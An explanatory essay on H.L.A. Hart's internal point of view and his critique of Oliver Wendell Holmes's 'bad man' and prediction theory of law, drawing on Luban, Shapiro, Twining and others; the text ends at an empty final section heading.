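# Hart's Internal Point of View and His Critique of Holmes's Predictive Theory of Law

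## What did Holmes say about the bad man and prediction?

The internal point of view is the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to conduct and as a ground for criticising departures from it. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart named the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he used it partly to attack the prediction theory of law. On that theory, a statement about what the law is amounts to a forecast of how courts or other people will behave. Its best-known version comes from *The Path of the Law* (1897), a lecture in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised law students to look at law as a "bad man" would.

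### The lecture

On 8 January 1897, Holmes gave the main address at the dedication of Boston University's new law school building. He was fifty-five, a judge on the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the state's highest court, and known as a scholar for *The Common Law* (1881). He would not join the United States Supreme Court until 1902. Seipp (1997), in *Holmes's Path*, reconstructs the event from letters and newspapers and reports that Holmes read from his text to a room so full that many students had to stand. The lecture is about how to study law, but Seipp estimates from the names in the *Boston Daily Globe* that practising lawyers, judges and professors made up more than half of the audience.

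Holmes gave the lecture no title. The university printed it as a pamphlet, a law students' magazine called it "The Path of the Law" that February, and the *Harvard Law Review* published it in March with some extra punctuation and one changed word. The title echoes Holmes's phrase "the narrow path of legal doctrine." He describes two pitfalls beside that path, confusing law with morality and confusing it with logic.

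Holmes used the
 phrase "confusion with logic" for the notion that a legal system can be worked out "like mathematics from some general axioms of conduct". He recalled an eminent judge who claimed to release no decision until he was certain of it, and he noticed that people blame dissenting judges as if one side had made an arithmetic mistake. Holmes thought that a choice between competing policies lies behind the logical form, and that the judge has often not put this choice into words even to himself. For example, a judge tells the jury that an employer owes an injured worker nothing unless the employer was negligent, because legal tradition confines liability to harm that a prudent man might have foreseen. The jury generally finds for the worker anyway, because much of the community wants employers to insure the people who work for them. Holmes wanted judges to weigh such considerations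 openly, and lawyers to learn economics.

Holmes discusses the confusion of law with morality in the earlier part of the lecture, which is the part that concerns Hart. Legal language is full of moral words (right, duty, malice, negligence), and a lawyer who takes them in their everyday sense will make mistakes. Holmes gives the example of a parson who, three hundred years earlier, had repeated from the pulpit a story about a man who helped to torture a saint and then died in torment. The man was alive, heard the sermon, and sued. The Chief Justice told the jury that the parson was not liable, because he had told the story innocently and without malice. By 1897 a speaker could be liable for a damaging falsehood without any ill will, yet lawyers still wrote "malicious" in their pleadings. Holmes half wished to banish every word of moral significance from the law.

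Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that this goes too far. Someone who wants to know which conduct will cost him money has to know what counts as negligent. Although the legal meaning of "negligent" has drifted from the moral one, calling a person negligent still criticises him for taking less care than a reasonable person would.

### The bad man and the prophecies

To keep law and morality apart, Holmes told his audience that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else "must look at it as a bad man", a person "who cares only for the material consequences" that legal knowledge lets him foresee. The good man finds reasons for what he does in his conscience, which the bad man ignores. But the bad man has just as much reason to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he too will want to know when the courts will act against him.

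Holmes also described law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He thought of statutes, textbooks and reported cases as general predictions, condensed so that people can remember and use them. On his account, prediction also explains why lawyers leave out some facts. If a client wore a white hat when he agreed to a contract, his lawyer doesn't mention the hat, because he expects the court to decide the case the same way with or without it.

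Holmes also held that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction that if a man does or omits certain things" a court will make him suffer for it. He thought theorists had the order backwards when they imagined that a duty exists first, by itself, and a penalty is added afterwards. He asked how a fine differs, for the bad man, from a tax of the same amount, a comparison Hart later turned against him. He also compared the wrongful taking of goods that cannot be returned with a taking of property that a statute allows on payment of compensation. In both cases the taker pays the fair value as a jury assesses it, and no more. Holmes could think of only two further consequences of calling one of the takings wrong, and he considered both minor doctrines that the law could do without.

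### A machine for $1,000

Holmes thought the confusion between legal and moral ideas was most obvious in contract law. He thought that a common-law duty to perform a contract was only a forecast that anyone who broke it would have to pay damages.

Suppose a seller has promised a machine to a buyer for $1,000, payable on delivery. Before delivery, a rival buyer who needs a machine at once offers $1,400. If the seller breaks the promise, the first buyer will have to spend $1,250 on a similar machine, and a court will make the seller pay the $250 difference. On Holmes's account, saying that the seller has a legal duty to deliver means that he will have to pay $250 if he does not. It does not imply that delivering is the better course.

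The bad man then compares what he would receive from each choice. Delivery brings him $1,000. Selling to the rival brings $1,400, less $250 in damages, which leaves $1,150. He breaks the contract because he ends up $150 better off. He would keep it if the damages were $450, since breaking it would leave him with only $950, and he would be equally well off either way if they were $400. He gives the promise itself no weight. Seipp notes that seventy-five years later, economically minded lawyers took up this view of contract under the name "efficient breach", though Holmes had not argued that such breaches benefit anyone but the person who commits them.

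Luban describes the underlying idea as a difference in logical form. People read the law of contract as the command "keep your contracts", but on Holmes's analysis it is "keep your contracts or pay compensation". Seipp quotes a letter of January 1896 to Edward Harriman, a young contracts scholar, in which Holmes denied that the seller makes a second promise to pay if he breaks the first. Holmes held that the law attaches liability to pay to the making of the contract, and that delivery cancels this liability. This explains his odd phrase in the lecture about people who "commit a contract", as they might commit a tort (a civil wrong such as slander or negligence).

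The example has weaknesses, and Holmes knew of at least one. Courts of equity, a separate branch of the English and American system, can order a seller to hand over what he promised and can jail him if he refuses. Holmes accepted that it made sense to speak of a duty in those cases, but he would not base a general theory on what he considered the exception. Seipp points out that three days before the lecture, Holmes had written an opinion ordering a party to perform. His friend Frederick Pollock, the English jurist, wrote back that in German law performance is the normal remedy and damages are the exception.

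Pollock also raised the harder objection that if a contract only gives the seller a choice between delivering and paying, it can't be wrong for an outsider to persuade him to pay. The rival with his $1,400 would only be helping the seller decide. Yet courts did treat such persuasion as a wrong, and Holmes had recently issued an injunction that forbade striking workers from doing it. Holmes could have answered that the outsider's liability is one more thing for a lawyer to predict. That would save the prediction theory, but it does little to support the view that breach is one of two equally lawful options, since courts stop the outsider because they regard the breach as a wrong to the buyer. Luban adds that some of the largest punitive awards in American courts have aimed to take away the surplus a defendant hoped to keep by paying rather than obeying, which in the machine case would be the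 $150.

### Two separate ideas

Holmes's bad man is a viewpoint for studying law, while his prediction theory is a claim about what statements of law and duty mean. Readers often confuse the two, and Holmes encouraged them to. He says the bad man wants to know what the courts will do, adds that he himself is "much of his mind", and goes straight on to describe law as prophecies of how courts will rule.

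Luban argues that neither follows from the other. A scrupulous seller of the machine could agree that her legal duty is only a forecast that she will owe $250 in damages if she doesn't deliver, and still deliver because she thinks people ought to obey just laws. She would hold the prediction theory without being anything like a bad man. Her moral reason would come from outside the duty, since Holmes reduces the duty to the forecast, but his theory is consistent with her having that reason.

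Luban's argument in the other direction seems stronger. A man who cares only about consequences will ask how likely the case is to reach a court, as well as what the court would decide. If he puts the chance that the buyer sues at two in five, the breach costs him $100 on average rather than $250, and he would break the contract even if a court were certain to award $450. Luban's own example is a taxpayer who cares less about what he owes than about the fact that the authorities randomly audit only two per cent of returns. Even a judgment against the bad man does him no harm if no sheriff collects it. The bad man therefore has to predict what sheriffs, police, neighbours and business partners will do, but Holmes's definition of law mentions only courts.

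The two ideas also have different histories. Seipp traces the prediction theme to an 1872 notice in which Holmes wrote, "The only question for the lawyer is, how will the judges act?" The bad man appears twenty-five years later. His closest precursor is "one who had no scruples", whom Holmes mentions briefly in *The Common Law* to make a point about conditions in contracts. Seipp suspects that Holmes got the idea for the character from an 1896 book of stories about a lawyer who teaches his clients to do terrible things that no court can punish, but he found no record that Holmes had read it.

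Holmes expected the bad man to give offence, and he asked his hearers not to take him for a cynic. He said that the law is "the witness and external deposit of our moral life" and that its practice tends to make good citizens and good men. He separated law from morals only for the purpose of learning the law, and he asked the students to imagine themselves indifferent to "other and greater things" only for the moment. A little later he washes the notion of duty in "cynical acid", so it is understandable that the disclaimer did not persuade readers. But it does rule out reading the separation as contempt for morals, whether or not he meant the lecture as a theory of law.

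### Austin, Holmes and Hart

The separation puts Holmes close to legal positivism, the view that law is a social creation whose existence does not depend on its moral merit, so that even a cruel statute can be valid law. John Austin (1790–1859), an English jurist, held a version of this view in which laws are commands from a sovereign, a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. The sovereign backs its commands with the threat of a sanction, a penalty or other unwelcome consequence, and to have a legal duty is to be exposed to that threat. Holmes advised students to master Austin, though he complained that Austin "did not know enough English law". He kept Austin's tie between duty and sanction, but he explained the seller's duty by the judgment a court would later give rather than by an earlier command. He also dropped Austin's interest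 in who gives the orders. Whether law came from a sovereign or from the spirit of the age, he said, the lawyer would still be looking for some order in the decisions in order to predict them.

In *The Path of the Law*, Holmes argues for keeping law and morals apart on the ground that wrong statutes "can be and are enforced". If a law fails because the people would revolt, it fails because it cannot be enforced, not because it is unjust. As an example, he recalls a professor saying that Germans would rise if someone added two cents to the price of a glass of beer. As Luban says, Holmes's argument assumes what it needs to prove. Believers in natural law, who hold that a sufficiently unjust rule is not truly law, have never denied that governments enforce unjust rules. Still, the position is recognisably positivist, and *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture for the essay's centenary, calls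 it "Holmesian positivism" and lists the prediction theory first among its four main ideas.

Hart, who held the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford when he wrote *The Concept of Law*, was also a positivist. In 1958 he had published what became the standard modern defence of the separation of law and morals, arguing that a wicked law is still a law, though it may be too evil to obey. He therefore did not object to Holmes keeping moral merit out of the test of what counts as law. First Things' *What Is Law?* describes him as faulting Austin, a fellow positivist, and the American "legal realists" who followed Holmes, for leaving out people who treat legal rules as reasons to act. In the machine case, such a person would be a seller who turns down the $1,400 because she has a contract, and who would think it wrong to take the money whether or not the buyer ever went to court.

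## What does Hart say that prediction leaves out?

To explain what moves such a seller, Hart first needed an account of what it is for people to have a rule. In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he compares two regularities in English life. People went to the cinema every week, and men took off their hats in church. Nobody thought that anyone must go to the cinema, but there was a rule that a man must bare his head in church (p. 10 in the second and third editions, which share page numbers). A prediction theorist can explain the difference by saying that a man who keeps his hat on will probably meet with hostility, and that officials will probably punish him if the rule is a legal one. Hart agrees that this is an important feature of rules, but he denies that it is all that "must" means.

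In his fourth chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart explains what a rule has that a habit lacks (pp. 55–57). A group has a habit if most of its members do the same thing, even if none of them knows or cares what the others do. Where there is a rule, people criticise those who depart from it and think the departure is a good reason for the criticism, and the person criticised usually agrees. At least some of them also regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, but they also have views about how everyone ought to move it. Hart does not say how many people must think this way for a rule to exist, and he allows for a minority who reject it.

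Hart uses the distinction against Austin's idea that law rests on a habit of obedience. Suppose a king, Rex, dies after ruling for years, and his son issues a first order. Nobody has a habit of obeying the son, so on Austin's account the order is not yet law. That people obeyed Rex does not even make it likely that they will obey his son. But if they accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds, the order is law at once. The rule also gives an observer grounds to predict that people will obey the order (p. 59), so here the prediction depends on the rule.

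### Accepting a rule

The chess players take the internal point of view towards their rule, meaning that they accept it. Hart says that people show this attitude by criticising others and themselves, demanding that others conform, and admitting that such criticism and demands are justified. They usually express it with the words "ought", "must", "right" and "wrong" (p. 57). He insists that this attitude is not a feeling. A person can accept a rule without feeling compelled, and a hardened swindler who disappears without paying his rent had an obligation to pay it, even though he felt no pressure to.

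Accepting a rule does not require thinking it morally right either. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, collects the passages in which Hart says so. On page 203 Hart lists other reasons for accepting a legal system, including long-term self-interest, concern for others, unreflecting tradition and the wish to do as others do. On page 257 he adds that some people accept a rule while aware, to varying degrees, that it is morally objectionable. Shapiro concludes that acceptance is a commitment to behave in certain ways. Someone who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises in evaluative terms those who do not, and does not criticise others for doing the same, and a judge might do all this only for the salary.

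Hart's notion of acceptance is undemanding, and some critics think it is too undemanding. But he wanted to restore what the prediction theory leaves out while keeping the positivist separation of law and morals, and he could not have done so if accepting a law meant approving of it.

### Judges, gunmen and fugitives

Hart's main attack comes in the fifth chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, whose notes list *The Path of the Law* among the predictive analyses of obligation. The objection he calls fundamental is that, while an onlooker can treat the breach of a rule as evidence that punishment will follow, a judge treats it as a reason and justification for the punishment (p. 84). If the judge in Holmes's machine case says that the seller had a legal duty to deliver, and means only that the court will make the seller pay $250, he has predicted his own order without giving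 a reason for it.

Hart returns to this in the sixth chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, where he considers a judge who calls a rule valid. The judge's statement is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision" (p. 105). Hart admits that the prediction theory is more plausible when the law is stated by private people, whose opinion gives way if a court disagrees. So his argument is strongest for judges, but Holmes was talking mainly about lawyers and their clients.

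Hart also asks what it means to have an obligation. A gunman demands his victim's money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. If the victim pays, we would say that he was obliged to pay, but not that he had an obligation to (p. 82). "He was obliged to" mostly describes the victim's beliefs and motives, since he expected to be harmed and paid to avoid it. It also normally implies that he did pay. But a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if he never reports and is sure that nobody will catch him.

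The gunman example alone does little to refute Holmes, because on his account too the victim has no legal duty, since no court will make him suffer for keeping his money. Hart knew that some theorists, including Austin, had defined obligation by the real chance of suffering rather than by fear of it, and he argues against them separately. If "he has an obligation" meant "he is likely to suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that a man has an obligation to report for service but runs no risk because he has fled the country or bribed the police or the court. But people say such things without contradiction (p. 84).

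The bribed court seems to me a stronger case against a theory like Holmes's than flight is, because flight more obviously changes a man's chances of capture than it changes what a court would decide.

 

Hart grants that people who break an obligation usually risk a sanction. He thinks there would be little point in telling people their obligations if officials hardly ever imposed sanctions. But what a speaker takes for granted in making a statement is not part of what the statement means. A cricketer who says "he is out" assumes that the umpire and the scorer will take the usual steps, but he is not predicting that they will. Hart makes the same point with statements about dead legal systems. He says these are usually idle but still have a meaning, even though there are no longer any court decisions to predict. A law teacher can discuss whether a rule of Roman law was valid as if Rome still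 stood, and a Russian exile can claim property under the law of the Tsars (p. 104).

### The red light

Hart then imagines an observer who watches a group from outside and records only what its members regularly do (pp. 89–90). After watching a busy junction for some time, he can say that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. He treats the light as a sign that drivers will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. The observer might predict hostile reactions well enough to live among the group without trouble, but he could not describe its members as having rules or obligations, because he has left out how they regard their own behaviour.

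A driver who tells a passenger "you must stop at the red light" makes an internal statement, which applies a rule that the speaker accepts. A visitor who says that drivers in this country accept a rule about red lights makes an external statement, which reports their acceptance without expressing it. Hart thinks that prediction theorists mistake internal statements for external statements about what officials will do (p. 105). The mistake attracted them, he says, because they feared that if a duty was not a forecast, it would have to be some invisible object behind the observable facts. On Hart's account, to say that a man has a duty is to apply a rule to him, and whether the group's basic rules exist depends on how people behave and what they criticise.

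Shapiro takes Hart to mean that an internal statement expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact, and so cannot be true or false. Shapiro points out that the case against Holmes does not depend on this strong claim about language. A judge who calls failure to pay a tax an offence seems at least to be condemning it, which is more than making a prediction.

### The bad man is an insider

Hart says that prediction theories leave out the view of insiders who accept the rules. Many readers take "internal" more broadly, to mean "as it looks to the people inside the practice". Shapiro finds this reading in the legal philosophers Stephen Perry and Gerald Postema, and argues that it would make nonsense of Hart's complaint that prediction theorists define the internal point of view "out of existence" (p. 91). The bad man is himself an insider, who lives under the law and has to decide what to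 do about it. Holmes carefully describes how he sees the law, so Holmes does not leave out the insider's view in general.

Shapiro therefore separates practical viewpoints, which belong to people deciding how to respond to the law, from theoretical ones, which belong to people describing it. A theorist's viewpoint is "hermeneutic" if it takes account of how the participants see their own rules, and "behaviouristic" if it does not. Applied to the red light, his map looks like this:

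| Viewpoint | At the red light | Hart's term |
|---|---|---|
| Practical, accepting | A driver stops because the rule requires it, and criticises those who drive on | Internal |
| Practical, not accepting | The bad man stops only because he might have to pay a fine | External |
| Theoretical, hermeneutic | An observer reports that drivers treat the light as a standard | External |
| Theoretical, behaviouristic | An observer records that cars stop when the light is red | "Extreme" external |

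Hart writes from the hermeneutic position. He can describe a legal system without accepting its rules, provided he reports that other people accept them. He expects any society to contain some people who accept its rules and others who, like Holmes's bad man, attend to them only as signs of possible punishment, and he wants a theory that accounts for both.

### The puzzled man, the fine and the tax

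The bad man appears by name in Hart's third chapter, *The Variety of Laws*, though Hart's immediate target there is the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. In Kelsen's extreme version of the theory, the law on murder only directs officials to punish people who commit it, and no law forbids murder itself. Defenders of this restatement say that it makes plain everything the bad man wants to know. Hart asks in reply why the law should not be equally concerned with the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what it requires if told what that is, or with the man who wants to arrange his affairs (p. 40).

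Someone making a will, for example, needs to know that English law requires two witnesses. If she has only one, she has committed no offence and nobody will punish her, but the will has no effect. Hart thinks that people mainly use the law to guide and plan their lives out of court, and that lawsuits and prosecutions are for when this fails. He compares Kelsen to a theorist who says that all the rules of cricket are really instructions to the umpire and the scorer. Such a theorist could restate every rule this way, but he would hide how the players use the rules to play.

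A defender of Holmes could answer that predictions help the puzzled man too. If a lawyer forecasts that the courts will uphold a will with two witnesses, her client knows what to do. But a forecast may not tell him whether the law forbids an act. Suppose a lawyer tells the puzzled man that if he does a certain thing, he will have to pay the state $100. That payment could be a fine or a tax. Both cost him the same, but only a fine marks an offence, the breach of a rule meant to guide his conduct (p. 39). The puzzled man was asking for exactly this information, which the bad man has no use for.

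Hart admits that the line between a tax and a fine can blur. Governments sometimes tax an activity to discourage it, and inflation can make a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully. He observes that offences then become frequent, because people no longer feel that the rule is a standard to take seriously.

### What officials must accept

Most ordinary citizens know little about what makes a rule part of their law, but officials need a shared way of telling. Hart calls this the rule of recognition, which a system's officials accept and which settles which other rules count as its law. His example is a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council (p. 107). The by-law is valid because an order by the Minister of Health authorised it, and the order is valid because a statute authorised the minister to make it. The statute is valid under the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No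 further rule makes that rule valid. It exists because courts and other officials in fact use it to identify the law.

Hart concludes that a legal system exists only if people generally obey the rules that are valid by its tests, and officials accept those tests, together with the rules for changing the law and deciding disputes, as common standards for their work (p. 116). Citizens may obey out of fear or inertia, without thinking that anybody ought to. Judges cannot treat the rule of recognition this way. If each judge followed Acts of Parliament only for his own part, and saw nothing wrong when a colleague ignored them, citizens would sooner or later face contradictory orders, and the single system would be gone. In an extreme case, only the officials might accept the rules. Hart calls such a society "deplorably sheeplike" and says that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he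 still counts it as having law (p. 117). A legal system could therefore survive if every private citizen were Holmes's bad man, but not if its judges took the bad man's attitude to the rule of recognition.

Shapiro makes this part of one of his three objections to what he calls sanction-centred theories, including Austin's and Holmes's. He argues that they cannot explain how a legal system exists, because its existence depends on officials' acceptance, which the theories leave out. He also objects that they ignore the motive of some people, who obey because the rule requires it and not to avoid a sanction.

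His remaining charge is that most of these theories make legal talk unintelligible. A subject who regarded the sovereign's laws purely as threats would consider himself free to disobey whenever he thought he could escape punishment, and he would not criticise a neighbour who did the same. It would make no sense for him to say that the sovereign had a right to his obedience, or that he had wronged anyone by withholding it. Yet people who live under law say such things all the time. Shapiro thinks this charge is more damaging than the one about motives, because it means that the theory could not be true of people who think in terms of legal rights and duties, whatever their motives. He adds that people can accept a rule, and so treat it as a reason, without its being a good one. He reads Hart as explaining how legal thought makes sense, not why anybody ought to obey.

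### The scorer's last word

Hart argues in his seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, that a court can have the final say on the law and still get it wrong (pp. 142–145). A prediction theorist might object that if no one can overturn a supreme court's decision, the law is whatever the court says it is. Hart answers with the example of a game that players score for themselves until they appoint an official scorer, whose rulings are final. The scorer may be honestly mistaken, or drunk, and credit a run to a batsman who never moved. The run counts, but the scorer's job was still to apply the scoring rule, and he applied it wrongly.

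In a game with an official scorer, the players may still keep score themselves. They apply the same rule that the scorer is supposed to apply, and they are not predicting what he will say. If he disagrees, his score stands, but theirs is not a failed prediction. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the players could only predict the score, and the scorer could never be wrong. Hart thinks the prediction theorist describes every legal system as if it were that game.

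Judges have more freedom than scorers. Legal rules have a core of settled meaning, but they also have what Hart calls "open texture", a margin of doubtful cases in which courts have to choose. Unlike a scorer's rulings, their choices can bind later courts. Judges could even agree to ignore the clearest Acts of Parliament, and if everyone went along with it, the system would have changed into scorer's discretion. But that possibility does not show that judges are free of rules now, just as the possibility of everyone breaking their promises does not show that promises do not bind (p. 146).

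Hart accepts that prediction has a real place in legal work. In a doubtful case, a guarded forecast of what the court will do is often the most useful thing a lawyer can offer, and even a clear rule can be stated as a forecast. But he points out that such forecasts usually rest on people's acceptance of rules. We can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because we know that chess players accept a rule about bishops (p. 147). In the same way, a lawyer who tells the seller of the machine to expect a judgment for $250 is usually relying on the judge to treat the rule about damages as one he ought to follow.

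## Did Holmes mean to offer a theory of law?

Hart's arguments assume that Holmes was trying to say what law and legal duty are. The legal scholar William Twining thinks Holmes had a more limited purpose, so some of the best-known criticisms would not apply to him. Twining, a former pupil of Hart's, told Atienza and Gama in *An intellectual journey with William Twining* that he heard the Oxford lectures that grew into *The Concept of Law* and was at first a devoted disciple. He then studied in Chicago under Karl Llewellyn, a leading American legal realist, and his enthusiasm for Llewellyn puzzled and disappointed Hart. When Twining reads a jurist, he first asks what was bothering the author at the time, and only later whether the answers are right.

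### What Twining thinks the bad man is for

In *The Bad Man Revisited* (1973), quoted in Strasser's *Holmes on Law and Morality* (2006), Twining wrote that the bad man differs from the good citizen in his "indifference to morality", and that the good citizen is not indifferent to prediction either. A seller who intends to keep her contract may still ask her lawyer whether a court would read it as requiring her to install the machine as well as deliver it. The objection to Holmes that only cynics want forecasts therefore fails. Hart did not make this objection, but his contrast between the bad man and the puzzled man can suggest it.

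In the passages that Strasser quotes from *Other People's Power*, Twining (1997) says that Holmes used the bad man for "quite limited purposes" and names two. The bad man's lack of morals dramatises the distinction between law and morality, and his interest in prediction gives law students "a more realistic standpoint" than an appeal court judge's. Students who learn law from appeal court opinions can easily start thinking like the judges who wrote them, though most will spend their careers advising clients.

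Twining also finds it hard to see how a careful reader could think that Holmes regarded judges, legislators or advocates as "centrally concerned with prediction". Hart's fundamental objection is that a judge who speaks of a duty is not predicting his own order. If Twining is right, this objection is aimed at a view Holmes never held.

Strasser doubts that the bad man serves the first of Twining's purposes. He imagines a country called Uprightland, whose constitution requires the law to match morality exactly. Bad men could live there, doing the right thing only because they feared prison, so their existence does not show that law and morality can differ. This is correct, but it seems a little unfair to Twining, who calls the bad man an illustration. Even in Uprightland, the bad man would find out what the law required by asking what the courts would do, without needing to consult his conscience.

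### The evidence for a teaching device

Holmes began the lecture with the words "When we study law", and Luban counts at least ten places where Holmes reminds his audience that study is the topic. Holmes offers "first principles for the study" of the law, and near the end he says he has been speaking about the study of it. He even separated law from morals for the "single end" of studying law.

Priel (2016), in *Holmes's 'Path of the Law' as Non-Analytic Jurisprudence*, explains how the bad man could help a student distinguish the influence of the law from that of conscience. If a good man delivers a machine that he could have sold elsewhere for more, the student can't tell whether he did so because of the law or his conscience. The bad man has no conscience, so if he delivers the machine, the student can attribute it to the law. Priel compares this to a social scientist who controls for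 one influence to measure another.

Strasser uses similar reasoning to explain an oddity in Holmes's account. Holmes's bad man treats a fine like a tax unless the law attaches some further consequence to one of them, but a selfish shopkeeper would surely care if the fine drove customers away. Strasser answers that Holmes had to leave out the neighbours' opinion for the same reason he left out conscience, because otherwise no one could tell which consequences came from the law. This also partly explains why the bad man never asks about his chances of getting caught. He is an unrealistic example of a selfish man, but that matters less if Holmes used him only to isolate the law's response.

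Priel reads Holmes's remarks about contract the same way. If someone objected that the law contains a principle, supported by a Latin maxim, that people must keep their agreements, Holmes would ask what a court does when someone breaks one. If it awards damages, the principle has made no difference to the court's response. On this reading, Holmes was making a factual claim about the common law of his day, which would be false of a country where the state forced people to perform their contracts. Priel very much doubts that Holmes saw any sense in asking about the nature of contractual obligation in the abstract.

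In *The Path of the Lawyer* (1997), Yale law professor Robert W. Gordon goes furthest in this direction, denying that Holmes was putting forward a theory of law at all. He compares Holmes to Uncle Alec in Louisa May Alcott's novel *Eight Cousins*, who arrives at a stuffy house, throws open the windows and gets rid of his niece's confining clothes. Gordon considers the bad man a practical joke like Uncle Alec's, "a deliberate provocation" to shock the audience into thinking. On Gordon's reading, Holmes wants his audience to ignore words such as "malice" and "fault", find out which facts make a person liable and what remedy follows, and then restate the rule in plainer language.

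In Gordon's view, the lecture is a set of sketches, each showing the law from a different side. This reading helps explain why Holmes starts by asking for a "business-like understanding" of the law and finishes by telling his audience that its more general aspects may give them "an echo of the infinite". It is hard to see how that ending fits if he meant the opening as a complete account of law.

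### Practice as well as study

Luban accepts that the lecture is about studying law, but he thinks it is also about legal practice. Holmes opens by explaining why people pay lawyers, and Luban argues that Holmes's ideas about law grow out of that description. Luban also reads the title as referring to the lawyer's way of life, though he concedes that the only path Holmes mentions in the lecture is that of legal doctrine.

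If Luban is right about practice, the bad man may be more harmful than he looks as a classroom exercise. A lawyer who assumes that every client is a bad man may help make it true. In Luban's example, decent people hire an aggressive divorce lawyer to protect their interests, but their decency soon stops mattering as the two sides' lawyers escalate the fight.

Luban agrees with Gordon that later readers have found too much in the lecture. He argues that treating Holmes as an early version of Hart, or of the realists Jerome Frank and Felix Cohen, distorts him. If Holmes had mainly wanted to show that a wicked law is still law, he could have chosen a law that his audience thought wicked, such as the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. His bad man could then have been an opponent of slavery who didn't want to risk the penalties. The audience would have seen that someone can be "bad" by the law's standards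 without being morally bad. Instead, Holmes contrasted the bad man with a man of conscience.

In Luban's view, apart from the obey-or-pay reading of private law and the warning about moral words, Holmes mainly shows that the law judges people by outward standards even when it uses words for states of mind. None of this amounts to a general theory of law. But Luban thinks Holmes's fondness for radical statements led him to claim more than he needed to, and Hart can hardly be blamed for answering the claims Holmes made.

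### What Holmes said elsewhere

Some of those claims are very broad. In the lecture, Holmes asks what constitutes the law, which he calls "the fundamental question." He mentions writers who think it is a system of reason or a deduction from ethics, and answers that it is the prophecies of what courts will do. Because his answer competes with theirs, it is more than a study aid. In *Holmes versus Hart*, Perry finds six main theoretical propositions in the lecture.

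Holmes also took the lecture seriously as a statement about law. Priel cites a letter Holmes wrote to Clare Castletown on 11 January 1897, three days after the lecture, calling it "my long projected discourse on the law". Strasser points out that Holmes was addressing legal professionals by publishing it in the *Harvard Law Review*, whatever he had intended for the students in the hall. Holmes reprinted it in his *Collected Legal Papers* in 1920.

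Holmes also expressed the prediction view outside the lecture. In his 1872 notice he had already said that the lawyer's only question is how the judges will act. In 1909 he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *American Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co.*, a dispute between two American companies over events in Central America, and described law as a statement of the circumstances in which "the public force will be brought to bear" through the courts. Here, at least, he used the definition for a legal argument rather than for teaching, to help explain why an American antitrust statute did not govern what the defendant had done abroad.

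Holmes returned to the idea in a 1918 essay, *Natural Law*, where he wrote that for legal purposes a right is "only the hypostasis of a prophecy". To hypostatise something is to treat an abstraction as a real object. Holmes meant that we imagine a thing called a right to explain the fact that courts will use force against people who do certain things, much as we speak of gravitation to explain how bodies move. This fits Hart's suspicion that prediction theorists were trying to avoid believing in invisible objects.

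His other remarks on duty are less consistent with a pure prediction theory. Luban quotes an early book notice in which Holmes denied that a person has a legal duty if the law means to allow him "an option at a certain price". On this view, a duty depends not only on the likelihood of having to pay but also on whether the lawmaker wanted to prevent the conduct or was content to charge for it. This comes close to Hart's distinction between a fine and a tax. In a speech of October 1899, Holmes described law as a "stern monition that the club and the bayonet are at hand" for those who cross its lines, which sounds more like Austin's threat than a forecast.

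There is therefore a much stronger case for treating the bad man as a device than for treating the prediction theory as one. Holmes introduced the bad man in 1897 for a carefully limited purpose, but he put forward versions of the prediction theory over forty-six years, in a review, a lecture, a judgment and an essay. Still, he often qualified it. In 1872 he was discussing the lawyer's question, in 1897 what he himself meant by the law, and in 1918 rights "for legal purposes". A defender can fairly say that he was describing law as it matters to the legal profession. The definition in his 1909 judgment is harder to explain this way.

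Scholars also disagree about whether the American legal realists, who wrote mainly between 1915 and 1940, meant to offer a theory of law. Twining told Atienza and Gama that the idea that realism was a theory of law is a myth. He said that for Llewellyn it was a way of looking at law fresh, whole and as it works. The philosopher Brian Leiter similarly claims that the realists offered no theory of the concept of law. If so, Hart was wrong to read their remarks about prediction as answers to his question, but this would not settle what Holmes meant a generation earlier.

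### Courts that get the law wrong

Rodes (1997), in *Non-Representational Jurisprudence*, observes that after defining law as a prediction of what courts will do, Holmes seems to fault them for getting the law wrong. For example, he says in the lecture that the highest courts have sometimes "floundered" because they lacked clear ideas on certain themes. If we read his definition literally, the law is whatever those courts will do, and it is hard to see how they could be mistaken about it.

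Rodes concludes that the lecture is best read as a set of fragmentary views from different standpoints, which is close to Gordon's reading. Holmes could reply that a court may reason badly and still settle what the law is. But he also told judges that they had a duty to weigh social advantage, and they cannot learn how to decide from a forecast of their own decisions. Jimenez (2011), in *Finding the Good in Holmes's Bad Man*, sees a purpose in the apparent conflict, arguing that Holmes separated law and morality in analysis so that people could reunite them consistently.

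Luban tries to reconcile the definition with the criticism. He admits that he objected in four earlier publications that judges do not predict their own decisions, but he now thinks the objection does not apply to Holmes. Holmes compares the law reports to the leaves on which the sibyls, ancient prophetesses, wrote their oracles. Luban infers that judges, who wrote those reports, make prophecies too. On this reading, a judge who decides for the first buyer in the machine case would be predicting that later judges will decide such cases in the same way. If they don't, her prediction was wrong, so a court can make a mistake about the law even if the law is a prediction.

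This is ingenious, but it gives up much of what the device reading was meant to achieve. Twining had defended Holmes against Hart by denying that Holmes thought judges were mainly concerned with prediction, and Luban makes prediction central to their work. His account also risks circularity, because the later judges will be predicting what still later judges will do. Luban answers that all of them are trying to foresee how the law is developing. He thinks Holmes identified this direction with social advantage, and he rejects the result as morally wrong, because the side that should win does not always win. Hart's objection also applies, in a new form. The seller who has to pay $250 can ask why a forecast about other judges is a reason to take her money, and the judge can't answer her with another forecast.

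### Which of Hart's arguments still apply

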